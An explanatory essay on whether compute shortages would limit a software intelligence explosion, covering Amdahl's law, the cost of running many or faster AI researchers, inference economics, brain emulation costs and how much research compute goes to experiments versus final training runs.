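# Compute bottlenecks as limits on how quickly AI research and simulated experimentation can accelerate

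## The argument for rapid acceleration and the inputs that research needs

AI companies use AI systems to help build their next AI systems. If AI comes to do most of that research, progress could speed up a great deal, because a company can run many fast copies of a program but cannot copy or speed up its staff in the same way. But researchers also need chips to test each new idea, and the supply of chips does not grow just because the researchers get faster. Compute is the calculation that chips perform, measured in operations or in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), and a compute bottleneck is a shortage of compute that holds research back. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks the possibility of such a bottleneck among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI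 progress driven by AI improving AI software, with no additional hardware.

### The argument in steps

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, according to a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

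Good's version turns on a machine cleverer than people. The version in circulation today relies on numbers and speed as well:

1. AI systems become able to do AI research, or most of it.
2. A company can run as many copies of such a system as its chips allow, and each copy can work faster than a person.
3. With so much more research going on, improvements come sooner.
4. The improvements yield a better AI system, which takes over the research, and the cycle repeats.

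The first step has already partly happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code. But code is the part of research that a computer can check most easily. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment from that summer in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished human papers. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and noticing when an approach had failed and they needed to start over. The test was small, and newer models have come out since. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI would complete research projects of several months by mid-2028.

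If AI systems reach expert level, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They calculate that its chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models used in one set of AI research tasks, on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's systems and that all the tokens would go to research.

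Chan and colleagues support the third step with a thought experiment. If today's human researchers were a tenth as numerous or worked at a tenth of the speed, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so a large increase in their number or speed should matter too. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* extends this reasoning by comparing three imaginary companies. One is slowed down, one is normal, and one is automated, with 200,000 copies of the best human researcher, each running 50 times faster than a person. On this argument, anyone who expects the slowed company to make much slower progress should expect the automated one to make much faster progress. The paper's best guess is a speed-up of around 20 times.

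The comparison is good, but it works only if gains mirror losses, and they may not. A restaurant with one oven and four cooks would suffer badly if three cooks left, but it might gain nothing from hiring forty more.

The fourth step explains why most of the debate is about software. A company can use a better program in its own laboratory almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote him and disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, or the loop may run short of an input it needs. That leaves open whether AI could cause self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster while human labour, chips and other outside inputs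 stay fixed.

### One idea, from proposal to finished model

The easiest way to see what the loop needs is to follow one idea through it. Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks of a new rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, and expects models trained with it to reach the same ability with less compute.

The proposal requires research labour, meaning the thinking, coding and planning that human or AI researchers do. A company pays human researchers a salary, whereas AI researchers use inference compute, which is the compute used to run a trained model. Once AI does the research, this labour uses chip-hours just as experiments do, and a chip running an AI researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time.

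The next step is writing the code, which also takes labour, and inference compute if an AI system does it. This step has clearly sped up. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Next, the researcher runs a trial, training two small models on the same data, one with the old rule and one with the new, and compares them. This uses experimental compute, which is compute spent on trial runs that test research ideas. The trial also needs data, meaning the text, code, worked problems and feedback from which a model learns. Finally, it takes wall-clock time, which is time as measured outside the computer. If a run takes six hours on the available chips, a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster than a human still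 has to wait six hours for it.

Interpreting the result also takes labour. A clear failure is enough to drop an idea, but an unclear result may require several more runs, perhaps with a larger model, before anyone trusts the answer. Anthropic tests each of its new models on a small version of this loop. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model, which Claude must make as fast as possible by repeatedly rewriting, running and timing it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The exercise suits a fast thinker unusually well because the runs involve only a small model and timing them shows clearly whether a change helped. An idea whose value shows only in a very large model needs much larger runs, and their results are harder to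 interpret.

If the new rule survives all this, it goes into the final training of a model that people will use. The compute used for this step is called training compute. Final training also needs large amounts of data and wall-clock time. Chan and colleagues say current runs can take three months or more. When the run ends, the new model can be used in the research, which completes one cycle of the loop.

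Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time taken by one round of AI improvement the generation time and argues that the debate has neglected it. The most extreme kind of intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities approach infinity by a definite date, cannot happen unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, even if each round brings bigger improvements. If every round had to include a three-month training run, there would be at most four rounds a year, though growth could still be very fast. But not every round needs a full run, since developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods shorten the training itself. Chan and colleagues mention both ways of shortening a round and say that nobody knows how much time they can save.

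Cunningham and colleagues present a diagram in which the inputs enter at two separate stages. Human labour, AI capabilities, inference compute and experimental compute combine to raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. (By one simple measure, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.) Algorithmic efficiency then combines with training compute and data to produce more capable AI. A laboratory could therefore get stuck at either stage, for example because it has plenty of data but no spare chips for testing ideas, or because it has many proven ideas but too little good data to train on.

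### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits output no matter how much the other inputs grow. People use the word for two situations, and the difference matters here.

Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 trial runs a month, and its researchers come up with 100 ideas a month worth testing. AI then multiplies the ideas by ten. If every idea needs its own run and nobody can tell beforehand which ideas are good, the shortage of chips is a hard limit, and the company finds only as many improvements as before. If the researchers can rank the thousand ideas and test the hundred most promising, more of the tests succeed. The shortage is then a drag, and progress speeds up, though by less than ten times.

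Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from the same fact, that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it. In his formula, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays fixed, 10 times as much labour makes progress about 3.5 times faster, and 100 times as much makes it about 12.6 times faster. Fixed compute therefore reduces the gains from adding labour but never stops them. Whether real research follows this pattern or hits a hard limit depends on how far labour can substitute for experiments, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

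Chips need not be the scarcest input. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the possibility that a company with a vast number of AI researchers would struggle to divide the work among them and combine the results. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Forward Future's *the bottleneck migrates* notes that Anthropic calls this Amdahl's law.

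The law comes from computer engineering. It gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of the job gets faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that speeds up, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. If the job originally takes one unit of time, the untouched share still takes 1 − p, while the other share now takes p / s instead of p. The new total is (1 − p) + p / s, and S is the old total, 1, divided by the new total.

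*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay on gwern.net, discusses a room in a Japanese cartoon where a year passes inside for every day outside. Subjective time, the time that a researcher in the room experiences, runs 365 times faster than wall-clock time, so s = 365. Suppose half of a research project is thinking, which can happen in the room, and half is trial runs, which cannot. With p = 0.5, the new total is 0.5 + 0.5/365, or about 0.501, so the project finishes nearly twice as fast. If thinking makes up nine tenths of the project, the new total is 0.1 + 0.9/365, or about 0.1025, and the speedup S is about 9.8.

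In both cases the speed-up is just below a ceiling of 1 / (1 − p), which it cannot exceed however large s becomes. The ceiling is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second. Doubling the speed of thought to 730 would raise the speed-up in the second case only from 9.8 to 9.9, while halving the slow share of the project from 10% to 5% would raise it to about 19. Past a certain point, then, the speed-up depends almost entirely on the size of the part that does not speed up. People can therefore agree about how fast AI researchers will think and still disagree widely about the result, because a slow share of 10% gives a speed-up of about 10 and a share of 1% gives about 79.

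All of these figures assume that the project keeps the same number of trial runs, each as long as before, and that only the thinking time between them shrinks. But if thinking took almost no time and runs were still slow, a sensible laboratory would think much harder before each run, design smaller runs, and stop failing ones early. The gwern.net essay makes the related point that simulated minds, unlike people shut in the room, can turn to another task while they wait. In a discussion headed *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one contributor who defends the law concedes that choosing experiments with superhuman skill could partly make up for slow execution, but insists that the slowest step can still hold back the whole process.

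The share of research time spent waiting for compute can also grow as AI improves. More ideas mean more experiments waiting for the same chips, and larger models may need larger tests. Amdahl's law gives the right answer if the research process stays the same, but AI researchers would have good reason to reorganise theirs. The overall speedup therefore depends on which inputs speed up along with the thinking, and on how far researchers can rearrange the work to rely less on the slow ones.

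## What copied or sped-up researchers cost and what they gain

A company that automates its research can use its chips to run more AI researchers or to run each one faster. Both options use the same chip-hours, but they suit different kinds of work. Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* tests the value of speed by imagining people who have enormous speed and almost nothing else.

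### The sealed chamber

Gwern asks what people in the real world would do with the cartoon's chamber, where a year passes for every day outside, and finds surprisingly few good uses. The occupants age a full year, and the door stays shut throughout, so they have only what they brought with them. A researcher whose hard drive fails in the first week cannot replace it unless he packed a spare. He cannot send the one email that would let him finish a project, and no one outside can warn him that his approach is wrong. He can read papers about rats but would struggle to keep a colony of them, and he cannot run a drug trial on patients who are outside.

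Some work could still be done under these conditions. A hedge fund could send in its analysts with a copy of all the market data and get a year ahead of its rivals. Google could send in its Android programmers and get a year's worth of new code back the next day, though other people would still have to test it in real use and deliver it to customers. Overall, Gwern expects that a world with such chambers would look much like ours, with occasional bursts of progress when a group came out.

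The same 365-fold speed-up could apply to an AI or to an emulated brain (a computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works). Gwern suspects that people who expect little from such speed are picturing a mind locked in the chamber, and gives four reasons why a mind on a computer would be better off. Some of these reasons matter more than others for an AI researcher, whose experiments are themselves computations.

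A mind running on a computer can keep in touch with the outside world. This matters a great deal in AI research, because the papers, code and experiments are all on computers that the researcher can reach at any time. But everything outside, including training runs, still moves at its normal speed. To a researcher sped up about 360 times, a web page that loads in one second seems to take about six minutes.

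A mind on a computer also costs less to sustain than a person in the chamber, who needs a year's food and a separate power supply. The mind uses the ordinary grid and chips from ordinary factories. But an AI researcher's thinking and its experiments compete for the same chips.

Copying is the most useful option for AI research that a mind on a computer has and a person lacks. If one AI researcher spends a subjective month learning a new field, the company can start a thousand copies that all know it. Changing how the researcher thinks is less certain to help, because somebody has to run more experiments to check that the change is an improvement.

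Finally, an AI does not age, so it could take twelve doctorates in the chamber without using up the best decades of its life, as a person would. However, a language model stores a record of the text it has read and written, and uses that record to produce each new token. The record grows with the length of the text, so when an AI researcher has a long memory of its own work, each further token takes longer and costs more to produce. A summary would be shorter, but it might leave out something that matters later.

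### A simulation inside a simulation

The cartoon does not allow a chamber with a speed-up of 365 to be nested inside another for a combined speed-up of 365 × 365, or 133,225. Gwern points out that computers do not allow speed-ups to be compounded this way either.

If a mind needs one unit of computation for each second of its experience, a computer that performs 365 units a second can run it at 365 times human speed. Running the mind on a second computer, simulated by the first, can't make it any faster. The programmers can set the simulated clock to any speed, but the real machine has to carry out every step of the simulated one, and it still performs only 365 units a second. In practice the mind would run more slowly, because simulating the second computer also takes computation. A shortcut might reach the same result in fewer steps, but then the programmers could use it directly and leave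 out the second computer.

AI researchers in a simulated laboratory could not train a model any faster in real time than they could outside it, even if a simulated year passed every real day, because real chips would still have to do all the arithmetic of the training run. A simulation can save time only if it leaves out part of what it simulates.

### The budget for copies and speed

Since real chips do all the work, a simple rule limits how many researchers a laboratory can run and how fast:

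copies × speed × cost per researcher-hour ≤ compute available per hour

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers at human speed. If an hour of subjective work takes the same compute at any speed, it could instead run 100 researchers at 100 times human speed. Either team does 10,000 hours of subjective work in each hour of real time, but the faster team can finish a long chain of sequential steps much sooner. If each subjective hour takes five times as much compute at the higher speed, the laboratory can run only 20 fast researchers.

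The rule makes the numbers in this debate easier to compare. The estimate that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million expert-level researchers assumed roughly human pace, so at 100 times that pace the same chips would run at most 200,000. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. That is equivalent to 50 million researchers at human speed. The forecast depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed for each researcher-hour. Without such gains or more chips, a laboratory can speed up its copies only by running fewer of them.

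### Why speed carries a premium

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training sets) from memory and do arithmetic with them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out how fast and how cheaply they can do this. In the simplest case, with the whole model on one chip:

time per token = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

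N is the number of parameters, and p is the number of bytes each one occupies. B is the number of bytes the chip reads per second, C is the number of operations it performs per second, and b is the number of requests it serves at once. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines its speed.

On Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI data centres use, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters when the chip processes about 300 requests together. Below that number, an extra request adds almost no time, because the chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch. This batching is the main reason tokens are cheap. *Minions* (2025), a paper on sharing work between small and large language models, puts the point where the two times are equal at more than 100 requests for most models and hardware.

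To make each request faster, the operator can spread the model over several chips so that each one reads only a part of it. The chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer of the model, and the more chips there are, the longer this takes. The first version of Erdil's formula for many chips is:

time per token = L · r · t · 2(√G − 1) + pN / (G · B)

G is the number of chips, L the number of layers, r the number of exchanges per layer and t the time for one message to pass between chips. For example, Meta's open model Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and 70 billion parameters of two bytes each. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per message. With 26 chips, the exchanges take about 2.6 milliseconds and reading the parameters takes 1.6 milliseconds, which allows about 234 tokens a second. With 100 chips, the reading time drops to 0.4 milliseconds,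 but the exchanges take 5.8 milliseconds, and the speed falls to about 160 tokens a second. So the model has a top speed on these chips, which spending more money on them can't raise.

Getting close to the top speed is very expensive. Each request in a batch adds to the traffic between chips, so an operator who wants speed has to serve fewer requests at once, which raises the hardware cost of each one. In Erdil's full model, a sensible way of running the much larger Llama 3.1 405B produces 61 tokens a second for each user at $1.31 per million tokens. The top speed is 122 tokens a second, with 48 chips serving a single request. At Erdil's rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $220 per million tokens, or about 170 times the cost for twice the speed.

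Newer chips have raised the top speed only slowly. For Llama 3 70B in a compressed format, Erdil calculates 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the H100. Better software can do more. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost. But as a rule of thumb, the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger is about ten times slower. If AI researchers become more capable by becoming larger, the most capable ones will therefore not be the fastest.

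Heat also limits how fast each chip can run. Gwern cites a comparison of transistors with neurons that suggests speed-ups of around 25 million times, but thinks power and heat would keep digital minds far below that in practice. An ordinary processor that runs at 2 to 4 gigahertz could pass 5 gigahertz with powerful cooling, which is a small gain for the effort involved.

Customers can now buy extra speed at a listed price. In February 2026 Anthropic began offering a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster at six times the normal price, or $150 instead of $25 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). Anthropic later charged $50 for the fast version of Opus 4.8. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) gives the same fast price for Opus 5 and a standard price of $25, so the fast version had fallen to twice the standard price. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists $40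 for up to 2.5 times the speed, and OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the same price and maximum gain for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers get the same model at either speed. According to Vercel, which resells access to Opus 5, the fast version uses more compute per request.

A faster researcher already needs more chips because it uses more tokens per hour, and these premiums raise the cost of each token as well. With capacity for 10,000 researchers at standard speed, a laboratory could run 4,000 at 2.5 times that speed if the cost per token stayed the same. It could run 2,000 if that cost doubled and about 670 if it rose sixfold. Prices can differ from costs, however. Anthropic halved the premium price for the first ten days, and the later fall may reflect better engineering or a smaller profit margin.

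The prices are also a poor guide to much higher speeds. AI 2027 equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, or roughly 670 tokens. Erdil's top speeds for five large models on H100 chips range from 106 to 215 tokens a second, so reaching 670 would take different chips, much smaller models or better methods of generating text. OpenAI promises that the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol will nearly always exceed 80 tokens a second, which is about six times human speed by AI 2027's measure. These comparisons are rough because an AI may need more words than a person to reach the same conclusion.

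### What an emulated brain would cost

Speed would be a harder problem for brain emulation, because nobody knows how much calculation a brain requires. In their 2008 roadmap for the field, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time at several levels of detail. Their figures for the three levels that workshop experts thought most plausible were 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 operations a second (AI Impacts, 2015). The lowest figure is for a model that tracks which neurons fire, the next adds the electrical state of each small segment of a neuron, and the highest adds the chemistry inside the neuron.

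An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, so the lowest estimate corresponds to 1,000 chips, the middle one to 10 million and the highest to 10 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, an hour of one emulated researcher's time would cost about $2,000, $20 million or $20 billion. A real simulation would not keep the chips working at their peak rate, so the cost would be higher. Even on the lowest estimate, running the emulation at 365 times human speed would take 365,000 chips. Besides computing power, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) list recording a brain's activity and mapping its structure as requirements for emulation, and they report substantial progress on all of them since the roadmap.

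People also disagree about how finely an emulation could divide a brain across machines. Optimists argue that nerve signals travel at only tens of metres a second, so each bit of tissue affects only its neighbours from one instant to the next. Each machine could then simulate a small cube of brain and exchange signals with the six machines simulating adjacent cubes. With a million machines, the emulation might run hundreds of thousands of times faster than on one.

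Sceptics reply that a neuron connects to thousands of others, so the machines would have to exchange many signals. Halving the width of a cube cuts the calculation inside it to an eighth, but the surface that signals cross only to a quarter. As the cubes get smaller, the machines spend a larger share of their time communicating, until adding machines no longer helps.

As a rough calculation, suppose the emulation updates 1,000 times per simulated second and the machines exchange signals after each update. If an exchange takes 10 microseconds, about what Erdil allows for one stage of communication between servers, 1,000 exchanges take a hundredth of a second, so the emulation could not exceed 100 times human speed even if the calculation itself took no time. With 10,000 updates per simulated second, the limit would be 10 times. The machines might need fewer exchanges because nerve signals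 are slow, and faster networks would also raise the limit. The optimists are probably right that a brain divides well across many machines, but running it at hundreds of times human speed would require faster or less frequent communication than this example assumes.

### Waiting for results

If a laboratory ran a researcher at 365 times human speed, a 30-day training run would last 30 years from the researcher's perspective. A six-hour trial would last three months, and the researcher would wait a year for a human manager who took a day to answer a question.

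The researcher could work on something else in the meantime, as Gwern suggests. But if it needs one subjective day of thought to prepare each trial, and each trial takes six hours, it will have prepared about 90 more trials by the time the first result arrives. To stay busy, it needs enough chips to run them all at once, so it is now short of experimental compute instead of time. It also has to design those trials without knowing how the first one turned out. Running them one after another would let it learn from each result, but 90 trials would take more than three weeks.

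The researcher could also slow down. Gwern notes that an emulation with nothing to do can drop back to real time, and a language model can stop, since it uses no processing power between tokens. The laboratory can use the idle chips for other work, perhaps for the experiments the researcher is waiting for. This spares the researcher 30 years of boredom and wastes little compute, but the training run still takes 30 days.

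Researchers could also use the extra thinking time to plan better. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the AI 2027 side argues that smarter researchers get more out of the same compute, and credits better algorithms with about half of AI's scaling since 2020. Sceptics answer that finding better algorithms takes experiments too, and that if the solution is smarter researchers, an intelligence explosion can't start until AI is already smarter than human researchers. A fast researcher is not necessarily a smarter one. It can spend years checking the design of a run for mistakes, which may well prevent a failed run or two, but it may still have to wait for an experiment to show how a new training method behaves in a very large model.

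### Many copies or a few fast ones

If faster researchers cost no more per unit of work, a few of them could do anything that many slow ones could, taking the tasks one at a time. The table compares three teams that cost the same to run and work around the clock, in the earlier example of a laboratory that can run 10,000 researchers at human speed.

| Task | 10,000 at human speed | 100 at 100× (no premium) | 20 at 100× (fivefold premium) |
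|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 separate checks of one day each | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| One chain of steps that would take a person 10 years | 10 years | 37 days | 37 days |
| A 30-day training run, then 30 days of analysis by one researcher | 60 days | about 30 days | about 30 days |

When speed costs extra, many slow copies are better for work that divides easily. Gwern's example is cracking passwords by trying huge numbers of guesses. Nobody would pay to run a computer for a year inside the chamber when 365 ordinary machines can try the same guesses in a day. Some calculations are hard to divide this way, including certain methods for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. But good approximations often exist for these, and Gwern is unsure whether any such problem would be worth the chamber's high running costs.

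AI research contains both kinds of work. Checking a thousand pieces of code for errors is easy to divide, but finding one fault in a training run usually isn't, because each test depends on the result of the last. The same is true of a long mathematical argument or a series of experiments in which each result suggests the next.

Copies also tend to duplicate each other's work. If 100 copies each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, they will cover only about 63 of them on average. Copies of the same model may cover fewer, since they are likely to favor the same ideas. A coordinator can assign different ideas, but the list keeps changing as results come in, and each change has to be passed on to every copy it affects. A single fast researcher working through the ideas in order avoids this problem if it remembers what it has tried.

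Gwern warns that researchers cut off from outside criticism follow blind alleys, reinvent things that other fields already know, and can easily waste a month this way. A group helps, but its members may all talk themselves into the same mistake. These observations are about people, and AI copies could turn out better or worse. Copies do start at a disadvantage, because learning from the same training can give them the same blind spots. If each reviewer misses one flaw in five, three reviewers who err independently will all miss the same flaw only once in 125 times, but three copies with identical blind spots will still miss one in five. A laboratory can reduce the risk by using different models as reviewers and by testing the idea in an experiment.

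A sped-up researcher working alone can have the same blind spots, and it can do a lot of work based on a mistake before anyone else checks. If it runs at 100 times human speed and a human colleague notices an error after a week, it has already done almost two years of work based on that error.

Anthropic similarly recommends the fast version of Claude for live debugging and rapid code changes, and the standard version for long autonomous runs and large batches of work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. An AI laboratory could divide its own researchers the same way, paying for speed when other work is waiting on a single answer and running cheaper, slower copies for everything else.

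## Why AI experiments need computing power, and what small ones can show

A laboratory with thousands of fast AI researchers would have plenty of ideas, but it would have to test most of them by training models. Training adjusts billions of parameters in many small steps, and the effect of an idea depends on the model's size, its data and its other settings. Theory can suggest promising ideas and rule some out, but it rarely predicts how much an idea will help, or whether it will help at all.

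Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that testing changes separately can be a poor guide to their combined effect. They altered one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute it then needed to reach the same quality. Swapping one common learning-rate schedule for another made almost no difference, and most other changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to a factor of 21.7 over an older type of model, but when they tested all the changes together, the gain was only a factor of 7.9.

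### From small runs to a large one

A comparison of two model designs usually starts with models that are far too small to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM and the transformer this way. The LSTM, the leading design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, which replaced it, can look back directly at earlier tokens. The researchers already knew that the transformer had won, but a laboratory choosing between two new designs today would follow much the same steps.

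They started with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Each design needs its own learning rate, because a bad choice can make a good design look poor. For each design, they tried 8 learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, stopping every run after 5% of the recommended amount of text. These 88 short runs gave them a rule for the design's best learning rate at any size.

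Then came the main runs, with transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of a similar range. They tracked each model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen, so lower is better. For each design they took the best loss at each amount of compute and fitted a curve through those points:

L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the number of operations spent on training. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The fit gave A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for the transformer, and A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's larger α means its loss falls faster as compute grows.

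The curves show that the transformer saves more compute over the LSTM when the laboratory wants a better model. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the 1.9 floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 of it. Gundlach and colleagues put the factor at about 77 at the budgets developers had in 2017.

The laboratory now has to decide whether to use the transformer for a large run. The biggest of the small transformers used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, whereas a large run in 2023 used about 10^22, tens of thousands of times more. A cautious laboratory would try something in between first. At 10^19 operations, the curves predict a loss of about 3.4 for the transformer and 4.0 for the LSTM. If a transformer trained with that many operations had a loss near 3.4, the laboratory could go ahead with more confidence. If the loss were 3.8, the laboratory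 should find out why before using a thousand times more computing power.

### Where research compute goes

The final experiments in that comparison took three days on eight chips, or at most 576 chip-hours. Compute would hardly be a bottleneck if all experiments were this small, but developers of useful models use far more of it to find a training recipe than to do the final training run.

The most direct evidence comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which reports the chip-hours used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The project used 8.34 million chip-hours, of which 6.85 million were for development, meaning searches for good settings, failed runs, tests of data mixtures and ablations (runs that remove or revert one component to see what it contributes). Development used more than four and a half chip-hours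 for every one used in final training. Generating training data took another 4.9 million hours on a different kind of chip, which are not included in the 8.34 million.

Development took 68.5% of the chip-hours in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It took more than 91% in every later stage, including 97.5% in mid-training, where the developers try out mixtures of selected data. The final runs in these later stages are short, but the developers tried many versions of each. In an earlier project that concentrated on pretraining, development took only about half of the compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages, since each has its own settings to search.

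Companies do not publish such logs, so outsiders rely on estimates of spending. In 2025 Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of released models such as GPT-4.5. His estimate relied on media reports, according to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, did the same analysis for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. To estimate the cost of the final runs, they divided the number of operations each model needed by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied by the hourly rent for a chip. They assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed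 in most kinds of training and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Because a company pays for research before it releases the resulting model, they compared each year's spending with the models released in the 12-month period that started three months after the spending year began.

| Developer | Final runs as a share of research compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | spending, from media reports |
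| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | spending, from company disclosures |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | spending, from company disclosures |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | measured chip-hours |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would drop to about 12%. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, not computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers wait between runs or look for faults, so final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the bill. Besides trial runs, the rest of the bill includes generating data and training models that are never released.

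Even so, four figures obtained in three different ways support the same conclusion. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), a study of the speech model Moshi, the final training run accounts for less than 4% of the compute. The OpenAI figure is the most likely to be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Nobody outside the company knows how it divides that sum.

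These shares also show the most compute that better judgement could save. If OpenAI's researchers had known the right recipes in 2024, they could have skipped the experiments and produced the same models with about a tenth of the research compute. Companies that can watch a leader get part of this benefit, because they learn which ideas worked without having to test the ones that failed. MiniMax's larger share for final runs is consistent with that, but Z.ai's share is not. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that both companies still use much more compute for experiments than for final training, so knowing what a rival achieved evidently leaves a lot to find out about how to do it.

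### Researchers and experiments on the same chips

OpenAI's product announcement *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports that the share of research compute used to run AI models that write and check the company's own code grew 100-fold in six months.

OpenAI gave neither the starting share nor the final one. Because the share grew 100-fold, it cannot have started above 1%. If it started at 0.01%, coding agents now use 1% of the research compute and take very little from experiments. If it started at 0.2%, they now use 20%. The announcement therefore shows that this use is growing very fast, but not whether it has begun to displace experiments.

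By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, $600 would rent about 12 chips around the clock. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day, enough to rent about 145 chips. The researchers were probably using fewer chips than these estimates suggest, since customer prices normally include a profit margin.

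Labs can easily move chips from one research use to another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Using a chip to run an AI researcher therefore nearly always takes it away from other work.

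Suppose a laboratory divides 1,000 chips between AI researchers and the trials they design. Each researcher runs on one chip and designs one trial a day, and each trial uses four chips for a day. With 200 researchers, the 200 daily trials use the remaining 800 chips, and every idea gets tested. If one idea in ten works, the laboratory finds 20 improvements a day.

Now suppose the laboratory runs 500 researchers instead. They propose 500 trials a day, but the remaining chips can run only 125. The laboratory can pick the most promising quarter of the ideas, but at least 16% of those must work for it to find 20 improvements, as before. If the extra researchers raise the success rate to 25%, it finds 31. If they raise it only to 12%, the laboratory finds 15 and would have done better with fewer researchers. Economic models of AI research differ mainly in how far extra thought can raise that rate.

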